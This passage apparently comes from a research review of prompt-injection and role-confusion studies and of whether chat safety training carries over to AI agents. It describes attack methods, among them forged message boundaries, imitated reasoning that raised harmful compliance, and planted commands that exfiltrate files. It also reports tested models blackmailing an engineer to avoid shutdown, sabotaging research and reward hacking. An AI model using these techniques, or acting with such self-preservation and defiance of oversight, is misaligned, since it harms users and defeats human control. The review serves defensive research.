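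They fine-tuned Llama-3 8B and Gemma-2 9B on these harmless examples, then tested the models as password checkers facing users who tried to extract secret text or get in without the password. The training raised Llama's resistance from 10% to 90% on one set of attacks, but only from 4% to 33% on another.

Some surprisingly simple attacks still worked. For instance, the model would follow a user's request to check the grammar of a sentence, even though its only job was to check the password. Grammar checking resembled the tasks that had appeared in system messages during training, so Wang and colleagues suspected that the model recognised instructions by the type of task. To test this, they swapped the contents of the system and user messages. The model's replies barely changed, which means it followed the familiar kind of task wherever it appeared. Adding swapped examples to the training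 data greatly reduced the failures.

Wang and colleagues then found a second shortcut. Developers often begin a system message with general remarks before the task. When the researchers put such remarks before the password instruction, the model's score on a simplified attack fell from 100% to below 50%. Putting the same remarks after the instruction lowered the score much less. The model apparently gave the most authority to the text nearest the start of the conversation and roughly equal authority to everything after it, regardless of the tags.

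The remarks added content as well as distance, so the researchers also changed the distance alone. A model receives each token with a number that gives its position in the sequence. Raising these numbers for the password instruction, as if it were further from the start, gradually made the model fail in the same way. This is an unusually clean matched design because the words and their order stayed the same.

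### Marking the boundary with position numbers

Extra training examples reduced this problem too, but Wang and colleagues expected each repair to expose another shortcut. They suggest that role tags are too weak a signal, since a few tokens mark the boundary and nothing distinguishes the tokens that follow. They therefore used the position numbers to mark every token. If the last system token has position $k$, the first user token normally has position $k+1$. They gave it the position

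$$k + 1 + d$$

and continued counting from there, with $d$ set to 256 or 512. If a system message occupies positions 0 to 8 and $d = 512$, the user's message starts at 521 instead of 9. Tokens within a message keep their usual spacing, and an attacker who controls only the text can't change the numbers.

The table shows the share of attacks that Llama resisted after each kind of training. The first three sets contain attempts to extract secret text, and the last contains attempts to gain access.

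| Attack set | Before training | Harmless examples | Harmless examples with a position gap | Harmless and swapped examples, no gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extraction A | 10% | 90% | 85% | 94% |
| Extraction B | 0% | 86% | 94% | 94% |
| Extraction C | 4% | 33% | 62% | 96% |
| Access | 4% | 33% | 37% | 72% |

The gap helped on three of the four sets. The drop on the first set is within sampling error for its 114 attacks. In Gemma, the gap raised resistance from 70% to 92% on set C and from 37% to 50% on the access attacks, while resistance on the other two sets was already 99% or more. Llama's accuracy on ordinary password checks was 98% without the gap and 96 to 97% with it. Fine-tuning the tags' representations had only a limited effect.

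Swapped examples did at least as well as the gap on every set, and far better on two of them. Models trained on swapped examples handled opening remarks better when they also had the gap. But the experiments used two small models and conversations with only one system message and one user message. An agent's conversation can contain dozens of messages in alternating roles, and it's unclear how well a numerical gap would mark the boundaries between them.

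### Measuring who the model thinks is speaking

A model that obeys an injected instruction may have misidentified the instruction's source, or it may have identified the source correctly and obeyed anyway. To distinguish these failures, Ye and colleagues built role probes, which are classifiers that estimate from a model's activations which role it assigns to each token. Role and style normally go together, so a probe trained on real conversations could learn to recognise each role's typical style instead. To prevent this, they trained the probes on identical passages of web text placed inside system, user, reasoning, assistant and tool tags. Since only the tags differed, the probes could learn only how tags change the activations.

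They then applied the probes to a conversation about gardening in gpt-oss-20b. On average, the probe gave the model's reasoning an 85% probability of being reasoning with the correct tags, 83% with no tags, and 85% with the whole conversation inside user tags. The style of the text produced the same internal signal as the reasoning tag, even when the text was inside user tags.

Ye and colleagues repeated the test on four open models, using user messages from 200 real conversations. They put the messages inside tool tags, as in a typical injection. The probes still gave the text a 76 to 88% probability of coming from the user and at most a 20% probability of coming from a tool. This is role confusion, in which the model internally treats text as belonging to the role it sounds like.

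To test whether role confusion affects behaviour, the researchers added imitated reasoning to harmful requests. This text was part of the user's message, but it argued for compliance in the style of the model's own private reasoning. It raised six OpenAI models' compliance with 313 harmful requests from 0 to 4% to an average of about 60%, with rates of 17 to 52% in the GPT-5 family and above 80% in the other models.

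Absurd reasons worked almost as often as plausible ones (60% versus 63%). But when another model reworded the text to remove the characteristic style while keeping the argument, the success rate fell from 61% to 10%. Before the rewording, the probe gave the imitation an average 79% probability of being reasoning, higher than the 68% it gave the model's genuine reasoning. After the rewording, the imitation's average fell to 29%.

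In a separate experiment on ordinary injections, the researchers hid one fixed command, to send a private file to an outside server, in web pages that an agent had to summarise. They presented it in 212 ways, some of which falsely stated who had written it. Across 1,000 attempts, the command succeeded 2% of the time when its probe score for similarity to user text was lowest and 70% when it was highest. The trend also held among the versions falsely attributed to the user, so the attribution alone doesn't explain it.

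### What the probes leave open

Ye and colleagues conclude that current models resist injections by memorising attacks rather than by perceiving roles. The rewording experiment is good evidence that style affects how much a model trusts a text. The evidence that the tags are lost inside the model is weaker, because linear probes measure each role along a particular direction in the activations. If style strongly affects the measurement along that direction, information from the tag could survive elsewhere without the probe detecting it.

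The link between confusion and success in the agent experiment is also correlational. Some ways of presenting a command may be more persuasive for reasons other than role, and the researchers did not change the activations directly. They probed only four open models, with 20 to 120 billion parameters. The attack also worked on closed models, but this doesn't show that those models represent roles in the same way.

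Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026) found in *Readable Before Actionable* that smaller models can represent whether a command is meant to be carried out. Their prompts contained a short command and asked the model either to execute it or to summarise a note containing it. A classifier trained on the models' activations distinguished the two requests with an AUC of 0.924 in Qwen-2.5 7B and 0.918 in Llama-3.1 8B. It did so even when the researchers reversed the relationship between quotation marks and the correct answer after training the classifier. A classifier that used only features such as length, position and punctuation scored 0.508, about chance.

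This result balances Ye and colleagues' finding without contradicting it. All the prompts in the test were user messages, so the model learned the command's status from the user's wording rather than from a role tag. A model could be good at understanding that the user wants a summary and still mistake a line in the document for a new user message.

Yu and colleagues also lowered this signal in one layer of Qwen, which cut the success rate of attacks in a controlled test from 46% to 26% without hurting ordinary tasks, so the signal seems to have some causal effect on behaviour. That effect depended heavily on the layer. In a separate test, swapping this component between two prompts never changed the model's choice of tool in layers 8 to 16, but changed 82 to 98% of choices in layers 18 to 22. Information that a classifier can read in an early layer may therefore not yet control behaviour.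 The two prompts asked for different tools and did not differ in role, so the later layers may combine information about authority with information about the next action.

### Content and structure as separate cues

The software separates messages with special tokens, so a model can reliably identify a message's role by looking back to the last one. Outside text can't contain these tokens because the software converts any typed imitation into ordinary tokens. In *Understanding and Mitigating Role Spoofing in LLMs*, Edelman, Edelman and colleagues (2026) investigated why models still make mistakes. They distinguish two unreliable cues: content (what a message says and how it sounds) and structure (anything that looks like a boundary between messages).

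One study tested frontier models on malicious tasks from AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents use simulated tools and encounter planted instructions. Each task came either from the user or inside a tool result that imitated a user message's content and structure.

| Model | Followed when the user asked | Followed when planted in a tool result | Second as a share of first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 28.6% | 29.7% | 103.6% |
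| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 46.9% | 45.2% | 96.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 49.8% | 47.8% | 96.2% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 66.6% | 61.7% | 92.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 65.5% | 43.2% | 65.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 34.8% | 22.0% | 63.1% |

If the models had judged instructions by their true source, the second column would have been close to zero. Four of the six models followed the disguised instruction almost as often as a real user's. The models refused many of these tasks whoever asked, which kept the absolute rates down. When Edelman and colleagues used harmless tasks instead, the disguised instruction succeeded more than 95% of the time on every model except Gemini 3.1 Pro (72.5%).

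The test favoured the attacker because the planted text reached the model unaltered, whereas a real product might remove anything that resembles a message boundary. Still, this is the closest comparison between roles in frontier models, and it suggests that the models rely on cues that outsiders can forge.

Different models relied on different cues. Edelman and colleagues gave models conversations with misleading content or fake structure, and asked whether a particular snippet had come from a tool. Gemini 3.6 Flash almost never made mistakes with misleading content but failed on fake structure. GPT-5.4 made more mistakes with misleading content than with fake structure. A test that used only misleading content would have ranked these two models in the opposite order from a test that used only fake structure.

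Edelman and colleagues then retrained Qwen3.5-27B, which had failed completely on both kinds of imitation, fake structure and misleading content. After training on one kind, the model handled new examples of that kind very well. But training on fake structure did not protect it against misleading content. Training on misleading content raised accuracy slightly on a few kinds of fake structure, to 36.2%, and did not help with the model's own message format.

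The researchers saw the shortcut change in a tiny model trained from scratch on invented conversations. After instruction tuning, the model identified roles by content and resisted fake structure. After further training against misleading content, it resisted misleading content but began to fail on fake structure. Its attention had moved from the words of each message to the nearest role label, real or forged. Training had replaced one unreliable cue with another, much as Wang and colleagues' model went from relying on task type to relying on nearness to the start.

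### Attackers who adapt to the defence

Testing a defence against a fixed set of attacks doesn't show how well it withstands attackers who adapt to it. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) therefore tested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and injections, using attacks tailored to each defence. Their automated attackers used the result of each attempt to improve the next, and more than 500 people also competed to break defences. Most of the defences had attack success rates near zero in their original evaluations, but the new attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them.

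Three of these defences train the model on attacks. AgentDojo's fixed attacks succeeded 2% of the time against MetaSecAlign, which is meant to protect agents from injections, but an adaptive search succeeded 96% of the time. StruQ, which trains models to ignore instructions in data, failed in every case tested. Adaptive attacks also succeeded 100% of the time against circuit breakers, which had already struggled against Crescendo.

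In most of the attempts against these trained defences, the automated attacker imitated system-level messages. This fits role confusion, since a rule to ignore instructions in data can't help if the model mistakes the data for a system message. The 96% figure is weaker evidence of role confusion than the attack method is, because an attacker with ample computing power and detailed feedback might find unusual inputs that fool even a model that is good at telling sources apart. These rates also describe the worst case, not the risk from an attacker who gets one try.

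Reminding the model of its task did not solve the problem either. One defence repeats the user's request after the tool output. *MLLMs Fail to Refuse when Using Tools Agentically* found that this step made agents more likely to refuse harmful requests. Nasr and colleagues measured attack success as low as 1% for defences of this type against fixed attacks, but above 95% against adaptive ones. Some successful injections presented the malicious action as a necessary step in the user's task, so emphasising the task gave the model no reason to reject them.

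### Newer hierarchy training

Nasr and colleagues argue that training on attacks gives meaningful robustness only if developers keep optimising new attacks while the model trains. In *IH-Challenge*, Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-5-Mini this way, using reinforcement learning. Average robustness rose from 84.1% to 94.1% across 16 benchmarks, which included tests by human attackers and conflicts unlike those in the training data. Unsafe behaviour fell from 6.6% to 0.7%, and the model became more helpful on general safety tests, so it had not simply learned to refuse everything.

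This is a substantial improvement on the 2024 method, but it doesn't show which rule the model learned. New attacks add more varied patterns to the training data, but if the attacks always arrive in the lower-ranking role, a model can still earn the reward by recognising them without checking the role.

*Improving Instruction Hierarchy by Learning from Goal-Goal Conflicts* (2026) pairs two text-processing instructions that can't both be followed, and runs a program for each to produce the preferred and the rejected reply. Neither instruction has to sound like an attack, so the model can't use suspicious wording to decide which one to follow. But the training set contains only English system and user messages, and the system message normally comes first. A model could therefore learn to obey the earlier instruction, which is close to the shortcut that Wang and colleagues found.

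*Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) trains a more detailed ranking, with five levels of authority, and gives more weight to serious violations. Models also learn about authority from data that wasn't designed to teach it. *When Context Gets Root* (2026) points out that assistants in ordinary training conversations nearly always follow the system message, which teaches a model to trust any text tagged as a system message. Software that puts outside text under a privileged tag therefore gives that text extra influence.

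### Giving every token a role

Changing the model's input could make the true source easier to learn. One proposal is a role embedding, a list of numbers that the software adds to every token according to its role:

$$x_t = e(w_t) + u(r_t).$$

Here $e(w_t)$ is the usual representation of token $w_t$, and $u(r_t)$ is the representation of its role $r_t$. Every token of a sentence in a web page then carries the tool role, even if the sentence sounds exactly like the user. Wallace and colleagues had already suggested this as future work in 2024. Another proposal puts the roles in separate streams instead of one sequence.

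Edelman and colleagues note that researchers have reported that role embeddings, position gaps and separate streams improve resistance to injections, but have not tested these methods against forged message boundaries. That test matters because a model can have reliable information about the source and still not use it. If content predicts the role almost perfectly during training, training does little to make the model use the embedding. Training would probably still need to include examples in which content and role disagree.

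### Injection results from 2026

Developers' own tests show rapid progress. According to the Japanese news service TechFeed, Anthropic developed its current injection benchmark with the security firm Gray Swan and two government institutes, one British and one American. The benchmark has 1,130 attacks in 28 scenarios that cover coding, tool use and screen control, and it replaced an older one that Claude models had nearly saturated. Claude Opus 4.8 failed 0.5% of the time when attackers had one attempt and 5.5% when they had 15. For Opus 5, released in July 2026, the rates were 0.2% and 2.0%.

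The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser based prompt injection* also reports that no attack succeeded in 129 browser scenarios. Even if those scenarios were a random sample, the true failure rate could be as high as 2.3%. In its September 2026 system card for Mythos 5.1, Anthropic calls the model its most robust to date on the external benchmark.

Earlier Claude models did much worse against repeated attempts. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives success rates of 4.7% after one strong attack, 33.6% after ten and 63% after 100. If every attempt had an independent 4.7% chance of success, the last figure would have been 99%, so some scenarios were evidently much harder to attack than others. The older benchmark was different, so these figures don't show exactly how much the models have improved since then.

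Results also depend on the environment the agent works in. Citing the February 2026 system card for Opus 4.6, VentureBeat reports that none of 200 attempts succeeded in a coding environment. When the model operated a graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time without safeguards. After 200 attempts, the rate was 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them. VentureBeat describes the attack as the same in both settings, but attacks on a screen and attacks on code may well have different content. If they do, dialogue state can't explain the whole gap.

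In OpenAI's tests, GPT-5.6 had low failure rates when attacks came directly through chat but higher ones when they came through tools and external content, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026). This difference is hard to explain by source, because tool output has the least authority and a model that reliably identified sources should reject instructions in it most easily. But the agent tests may have used stronger attacks.

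Opus 5's near-perfect scores seem to conflict with Edelman and colleagues' experiment, where it followed 29.7% of the disguised instructions. The tasks differed, and Edelman and colleagues let the attacker insert any text. Anthropic also uses linear probes to flag injected instructions for Opus 5, so some product results may reflect the probes as well as the model's own training. But a model that recognises a very wide range of attacks without reliably tracking who wrote each instruction would probably show a similar contrast.

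### Could recognising attacks be enough?

Pattern recognition has a hard limit when an attacker's instruction is identical to a reasonable request from the user. Suppose that a model follows an instruction with probability $g$, whichever role it comes from. It then obeys the attacker with probability $g$ and fails the user with probability $1-g$. These two error rates always add up to 1:

$$g + (1-g) = 1.$$

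A model that follows such instructions 5% of the time, whatever their source, would block 95% of the attacks but also ignore 95% of the user's own requests. More training on the wording can only reduce one error by increasing the other. A model can avoid both errors if it distinguishes instructions by the role they appear in.

Most injections are easier to detect than this. They may contain unusual phrasing, appear in the middle of an unrelated page or ask for something that has nothing to do with the user's task. A model that recognises all these signs could stop mass-produced attacks without knowing the source, and the results for Opus 5 suggest that this works well. Recognising these signs is a weaker defence against an attacker who targets one system and can keep trying, as the attackers in Nasr and colleagues' experiments did.

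Ye and colleagues also object that training a model to rely less on any text resembling a forged chain of thought may make it rely less on its own reasoning, because it can't distinguish the two. Its written reasoning would then be a less reliable guide to what it does next. They don't measure this effect, so its size is unknown.

The software around a model always has access to the true role of every message, and Edelman and colleagues use this to detect role confusion. If a probe indicates that the model is treating part of a tool result as user text, the software can flag the mismatch. The researchers trained their probes on invented conversations filled with random tokens, so that the probes could not learn from style. The probes separated clean tool results from successful imitations almost perfectly, including in settings not used for training. They also outperformed probes that followed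 Ye and colleagues' design more closely, and probes trained directly on injections.

Asking the model who wrote each passage also revealed the confusion, but attackers could defeat this check by telling the model how to answer. The probes still caught those attacks, though they can't catch an injection that works without imitating another role. Nasr and colleagues broke several detectors once their attackers could see the detectors' scores, so the probes need to be tested the same way.

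## Does safety training on chat carry over to agents?

Safety training on chat can carry over to agents, sometimes almost completely, but how far depends heavily on what the chat examples teach. Training on plain examples of good behaviour has had little effect, even when the examples closely resembled the test. Training on replies that explain the reasons for a choice has worked much better, even with no tools in the training data. But most of this evidence is about what agents choose to do on their own, not whether they refuse a user's harmful request.

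*Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes harmful compliance, in which a model follows a harmful request, from agentic misalignment, in which it pursues its own aim against its instructions. An agent that helps its user commit fraud is complying with a harmful request, whereas blackmailing an engineer to avoid being replaced is agentic misalignment, because nobody asked for the blackmail and so there was no request to refuse. The laboratories' training studies mostly measure agentic misalignment. The most direct evidence on harmful compliance is still Nawal and colleagues' pilot, in which training on written refusals removed some harmful tool calls but not all.

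### What Claude 4's training left out

In 2025, Anthropic tested models as agents in fictional dilemmas. In the best-known one, the agent learns that it will be shut down and finds information it could use to blackmail an engineer. Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the engineer in up to 96% of runs, according to *Teaching Claude why*, the short version of Anthropic's later research on the problem. The full version, *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), covers the search for a cause and the changes to training that followed.

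The researchers considered three explanations. The rewards in safety training might have accidentally encouraged the behaviour, training for other abilities might have caused it, or safety training might have had gaps that left the model to fall back on what it had learned in pretraining. They now think the gaps were largely responsible. The vast majority of Claude 4's safety training was ordinary chat without agentic tool use, which had been enough while people mainly used the models for chat.

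This is close to the state-bound hypothesis, including the fallback to a baseline outside the training states. Kutasov and colleagues suggest that the model treats the test as the opening of a dramatic story and acts as an AI in such a story would be likely to act. In one test about sabotaging cancer research, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved much more when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. Training a base model on 14 million tokens of stories about well-behaved AIs also reduced misbehaviour, even with the same fine-tuning data afterwards. Misbehaviour did not grow during reinforcement learning, as we would expect it to if the rewards were the cause.

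These results support the idea that Claude 4 fell back on its pretraining, but they don't show that the lack of tools in its chat training data caused this. That data probably also contained few situations in which the AI's own survival was at stake, so the tests differed from it in subject as well as in dialogue state.

### Good behaviour without reasons

The researchers tried the obvious remedy, which was to train on situations like the test. They had Claude write tens of thousands of honeypots, scenarios that give a model a goal and a tempting but unethical way to achieve it. They collected responses and kept about 10,000 transcripts, or 30 million tokens, in which the assistant did not take the unethical option. Fine-tuning Claude Sonnet 4 on these transcripts reduced its average misalignment rate only from 22% to 15% across three tests, in which the model could blackmail someone, sabotage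 research or frame someone for a crime.

Kutasov and colleagues then produced new responses with added instructions in the system message, for example to be open about uncertainty and leave final decisions to humans, and removed these instructions before training. In these responses, the assistant still declined the bait but was more likely to discuss the ethics of the choice in its visible reply. The datasets did not use the models' separate private reasoning. Training on the best version of this data reduced misalignment to about 3%, and training on a larger set of about 85 million tokens reduced it to about 1%.

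So training examples can closely match the test in both subject and state and still have little effect. Here, the filtered transcripts may have mostly repeated what Sonnet 4 already did. It avoided the bait 78% of the time before the extra training, and filtering its ordinary responses selects more of the same behaviour. A reply that weighs the options and explains why blackmail is wrong gives the model more to learn from.

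### Advice to a user with a dilemma

The researchers' most efficient dataset, the difficult advice data, contained no agents. In it, a *user* faces the dilemma and could reach a reasonable goal by breaking a norm or getting around oversight, while the assistant only gives advice. In one example, a security architect for a power grid asks how far automated defences should be allowed to act without human approval. The assistant declines to pick a threshold, explains why the decision belongs to several groups of people, and suggests ways to speed up approval without giving the software more authority.

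Training on three million tokens of this advice matched the best result from the honeypots, with 28 times less data. The result again depended on how the replies were written. Claude drafted each reply, then rewrote it to fit the relevant part of its constitution, Anthropic's document describing how the model should think and behave. Without the rewriting, misalignment was 19%. The researchers report that rewriting reduced it 19-fold, which puts the final rate at about 1%.

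The results nearly amount to a matched comparison of the kind used to separate the effects of content from those of dialogue state. The table gives Sonnet 4's misalignment rate after each kind of training; the rate was 22% before.

| Training scenario | Simpler replies | Replies with more developed reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| An agent faces a temptation, as in the test | 15% | 3%, or 1% with more data |
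| A user asks for advice in chat | 19% | About 1% |

Improving the replies lowered misalignment by 12 to 18 points, much more than moving from agent scenarios to chat advice, which changed it by no more than about 4. The comparison isn't fully matched, because the datasets differed in size and even the simpler advice replies came from a model instructed to follow the constitution.

A strict state-bound rule can't explain the bottom right cell. Under that rule, chat training has no reach into tool use, so the misalignment rate should have stayed at 22%. The share of misbehaviour that the advice removed was instead

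$$\frac{22 - 1}{22} \approx 0.95.$$

The advice and the test had very different dialogue states but fairly similar subjects, since both involve norms, oversight and whether a good goal justifies bad means. We would expect this result if the model had learned a rule about the subject that applies across states. But Sonnet 4 was already a finished model with experience of using tools, so it may have been easier for the advice to extend an existing habit to agentic work than to create a new one.

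More chat data without tools solved the problem, which suggests that the lack of tools in the earlier chat data was not the main cause. At least part of the gap must have come from what the earlier data taught or failed to teach.

Training close to the test lowered the misalignment rate on the honeypots but did not improve behaviour on a broader automated assessment. The model trained on advice did best on that assessment's overall measure of misaligned behaviour. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained on synthetic honeypots, almost never resorted to blackmail, but in situations far from its training it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had not received that training.

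This makes the scores of released models harder to interpret. Anthropic reports that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has had a perfect score on the blackmail test. But Haiku 4.5 was also trained on honeypots, and later models' pretraining data may have included descriptions of the test, which Anthropic had published by then. The experiments avoid this second problem by using models pretrained before the test was published.

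### Tools that the model never uses

A later experiment in the same study tested the effect of dialogue state more directly. It applied reinforcement learning to an early version of Sonnet 4 that had received only supervised fine-tuning. The original training environments covered many topics, but most had a harmful request or jailbreak attempt in the user's message and a short system message or none.

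Kutasov and colleagues made a second set of environments from the same user messages. They added tool definitions, which describe functions the model could call, and wrote longer and more varied system messages, some of them written to make the harmful request seem acceptable. The tools were never useful for the request, and a human user was always present, so the environments were still chat. When they mixed the new environments with the originals, the model improved faster on the honeypot tests.

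The size of the benefit is unclear. The study's introduction calls the reduction in misalignment substantial, while the section on the experiment calls the improvement "small but significant". The results appear as learning curves, with no number given for the difference.

Still, this is some evidence that refusal training is partly tied to dialogue state. A model that refused based only on harm would not need training with irrelevant tool definitions. If the model had instead learned to behave well mainly in prompts that looked like plain chat, including tool definitions in training would extend that behaviour to more kinds of prompts. But training on the original environments also improved results on the agentic tests, so the good behaviour wasn't confined to plain chat.

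The researchers changed both the system messages and the tools, so either change could have produced the benefit. A system message that argues for helping also changes the content, because it makes the request harder to refuse. To separate these effects, the researchers would need one run with only the tools added and another with only the new system messages. The training and the tests also covered different behaviours, since the model practised refusing users' requests and the tests measured its own choices as an agent.

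### Good answers in chat, bad choices at work

A model can look aligned in conversation while behaving badly as an agent. Some of the clearest examples come from research on reward hacking, where a model exploits a flaw in the scoring to get a high score instead of doing the task. In a 2025 Anthropic study, models learned to reward hack and, at about the same point in training, began to misbehave in other ways, such as trying to sabotage safety work. In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues take this as evidence that training on a narrow fault can shift a model's behaviour broadly.

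A broad shift may not show up in chat. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026) cites a later Anthropic experiment with Hacker-Opus, a model that researchers had trained to seek reward. The model took destructive actions to get reward, but chat tests could not distinguish it from an ordinary reference model.

Baines and colleagues produced a similar split under more controlled conditions. They invented a world in which an AI dispatcher assigns trading ships to routes, following either a charter of fair-sharing rules or the lowest price. They first trained GLM-4.5-Air, an open model with about 110 billion parameters, on 190 million tokens that included documents describing dispatchers who follow the charter. They then trained it on 8,192 assignments in which the charter and the lowest price led to the same choice. When the two later conflicted, the model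 followed the charter 90% of the time.

Replacing 164 of the practice examples, or 2%, with ones that favoured the lowest price reduced this figure to 13%. The model retained its knowledge of the charter, and its chat answers still stated a preference for rules over profit about as often as before. This gap appeared in single-turn tasks without tools. Some apparent gaps between chat and agentic work may therefore be gaps between describing a rule and applying it, whatever the output channel.

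### Teaching the rules before the examples

Training on the charter documents is an example of alignment midtraining, an extra stage between pretraining and fine-tuning in which a model is trained on articles, stories and other documents about how an AI should behave. This stage is meant to teach the model the purpose of later training examples, so that it applies the right lesson in new situations.

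In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained two copies of Llama 3.1 8B on documents that gave different reasons for the same cheese preferences, such as cream cheese over Brie. One set of documents appealed to affordability and the other to American culture. They then fine-tuned both copies on the same cheese preference data. The copy trained on the affordability documents came to prefer cheaper items in areas such as art and transport, while the copy trained on the American culture documents gave more pro-American answers about politics. Since the fine-tuning was identical, the documents determined which general rule each copy learned.

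They then applied the method to agentic misalignment. The documents discussed a specification that covered self-preservation, including why fear of being shut down can distort judgment. The fine-tuning examples were single-turn conversations consistent with the specification. In the test, a company's email agent discovered that it might be replaced and could prevent this by causing harm. The table shows the misalignment rates of two open models with 32 billion parameters.

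| Training | Qwen2.5-32B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Before the added training | 68% | 54% |
| Single-turn chat with written reasoning | 48% | 14% |
| Documents, then single-turn chat | 5% | 7% |

How well chat training carries over to agents depends on the model. The same kind of chat training removed 29% of the misbehaviour in Qwen2.5 and 74% in Qwen3. Adding training on documents raised these shares to 93% and 87%. Li and colleagues conclude that neither stage alone comes close to the combination. That is fair for Qwen2.5 but less so for Qwen3, where the misbehaviour rate after chat training with reasoning was only 7 points higher than after the combination.

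Adding more chat examples narrowed the difference further. The researchers varied the number of fine-tuning examples from 1,250 to 80,000. At 80,000, Qwen3's misalignment fell almost to zero with or without the documents, as long as the chat examples included written reasoning. Single-turn chat alone can therefore be enough for this test. The documents mainly reduced the amount of chat data needed, by a factor of about 10 for Qwen3 with written reasoning and 40 to 60 in the other comparisons.

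Explaining the reasons behind the rules helped here too. With a specification containing only rules, Qwen2.5 reinterpreted its safety policies to justify a harmful action in 20% of cases, compared with 12% when the specification had more detailed rules and 2% when it explained the values behind them. However, all of these specifications came from researchers who knew what misbehaviour they wanted to prevent, so the training and the test covered similar subjects even though their dialogue states were very different.

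### When the effect disappears

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reported a much less encouraging result in March 2026. Researchers trained three versions of a model similar to o4-mini, one of the company's smaller reasoning models. They trained one version on 230,000 documents about AIs that made good choices in fictional scenarios and another on the same number about AIs that made bad choices. The third skipped this stage. They then trained all three to reason about mathematics, code and other problems.

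On multiple-choice questions close to the documents, the version trained on documents about good AIs scored best and the one trained on documents about bad AIs scored worst, as expected. In more realistic chat tests, the two sets of documents had mostly similar effects, and both versions did as well as or better than the one trained on neither. In agentic tests, which included chances to break rules secretly or cheat on impossible coding tasks, the three versions' average scores did not differ significantly.

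The effect clearly weakened with distance, but much of it was already missing in the chat tests, so the result isn't a clean example of training that works in chat and fails with tools. OpenAI had also left safety training out of the later stages to isolate the effect of the documents. In Li and colleagues' experiments, the documents worked best when followed by chat examples of good behaviour, which OpenAI's models didn't get. The two studies are compatible if midtraining mainly affects what a model learns from later safety training. This is only one possible explanation, because the studies also used different documents and models.

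Anthropic's experiments fall in between. With a large set of documents about the constitution and stories about good AIs, the blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%, although the chat training that followed was generic. Kutasov and colleagues then used reinforcement learning to train several versions of a smaller Claude model for harmlessness. The versions that began better aligned kept their lead, and in this case the later training reinforced what the documents had taught.

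When later training doesn't reinforce the documents, their effect can be weak. Baines and colleagues gave models documents covering all seven clauses of the shipping charter but demonstrated only five in fine-tuning. With the documents, GLM-4.5-Air followed the other two clauses 53% of the time instead of 19%, and a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model followed them 37% of the time instead of 26%. These gains shrank when the documents described the two clauses instead of giving worked examples of them. The task was artificial, and most conditions had only one training run. But if description alone transfers this unevenly in a simple task, documents about good conduct are an unreliable substitute for examples of it.

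### Rewarding good traits in conversation

Jagadeesh and colleagues, also at OpenAI, trained a model with reinforcement learning on conversations about realistic problems. They wrote scenarios in 12 areas, including health, law and engineering, to test 15 traits such as truthfulness, caution about irreversible harm and openness to correction. A grader scored each reply against criteria for the relevant trait. These conversations made up 5% of the training data, and the other 95% was OpenAI's standard mix. They also trained a comparison model on the standard mix alone, using the same amount of computation.

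The model with trait training did better on 44 of 53 other tests, and its average gain across all 53 was 9.1 percentage points. The difference was statistically significant on 30 tests, while the model did significantly worse on 3. The improvements included agentic tests and a test of deceptive tool use, although the researchers had not specifically rewarded good behaviour with tools.

A narrower version of the experiment, in which the added 5% consisted only of health conversations, is better evidence of transfer. The model did better than the comparison model on 17 of 19 evaluations unrelated to health. On impossible coding tasks, where passing the tests requires cheating, its alignment score rose from 0.136 to 0.400. Health advice and coding tasks differ in subject, kind of temptation and dialogue state, so a rule tied to the training states is very unlikely to have produced this improvement.

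Jagadeesh and colleagues also tested whether the conversations themselves caused the gains. They trained another model on the full set of trait conversations but rewarded general helpfulness instead of the traits. This model did not improve significantly on any of ten representative tests, whereas the model rewarded for the traits improved significantly on seven. As in Anthropic's experiments, what the training rewarded or demonstrated mattered more than the situations it covered.

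Refusal accounts for some of the improvement. On the alignment tests, the trained model refused 23.9% of the time, compared with 13.2% for the comparison model. In everyday chats, refusals rose from 1.5% to 2.7%. When the researchers compared only cases in which neither model refused, the trained model still did better on 19 of 20 tests. Refusal is therefore unlikely to explain the whole gain, although excluding refusals can also change the mix of cases being compared.

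The standard mix may have included plenty of tool use, which would have given the model practice in agentic states even though it received no trait rewards there. The transfer between states would still hold, but the method might need a model already trained to work as an agent.

### How far apart were training and test?

The table compares the studies by how far the added training was from the agentic test.

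| Study | Added training | Agentic test | Main differences | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kutasov and colleagues | Agents declining a temptation, without developed reasons | Blackmail, sabotage, framing | Few | Misalignment fell from 22% to 15% |
| Kutasov and colleagues | Reasoned advice to users in chat | The same | State, and who faces the dilemma | Fell from 22% to about 1% |
| Li and colleagues | Documents about self-preservation, then single-turn chat | Email agent facing replacement | State | Fell from 68% to 5% and from 54% to 7% |
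| OpenAI | Documents about AIs making good choices | Secret rule-breaking, impossible coding tasks | State, format and much of the subject | No significant difference |
| Jagadeesh and colleagues | Rewarded conversations about health | Impossible coding tasks | State, subject and kind of temptation | Alignment score rose from 0.136 to 0.400 |

Similarity between the training and the test doesn't predict the results on its own. The training most similar to its test had one of the weakest effects, while rewarding the assistant in health conversations improved its behaviour in coding tasks. The successful methods all trained the assistant to show good judgment in its own replies, and most included its reasons. OpenAI's documents instead described good choices by other AIs, and no later training taught the assistant to act on them.

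*Synthetic document finetuning for instilling positive traits* reports a test from a third laboratory, Google DeepMind. Researchers trained Gemini 3 Flash on single-turn conversations in which it gave advice on difficult situations. They chose four tests to differ from this training, two involving long or adversarial conversations and two involving tools. Chat fine-tuning produced mild to significant improvement on all four. Midtraining helped on most, though the team spent weeks getting it to work.

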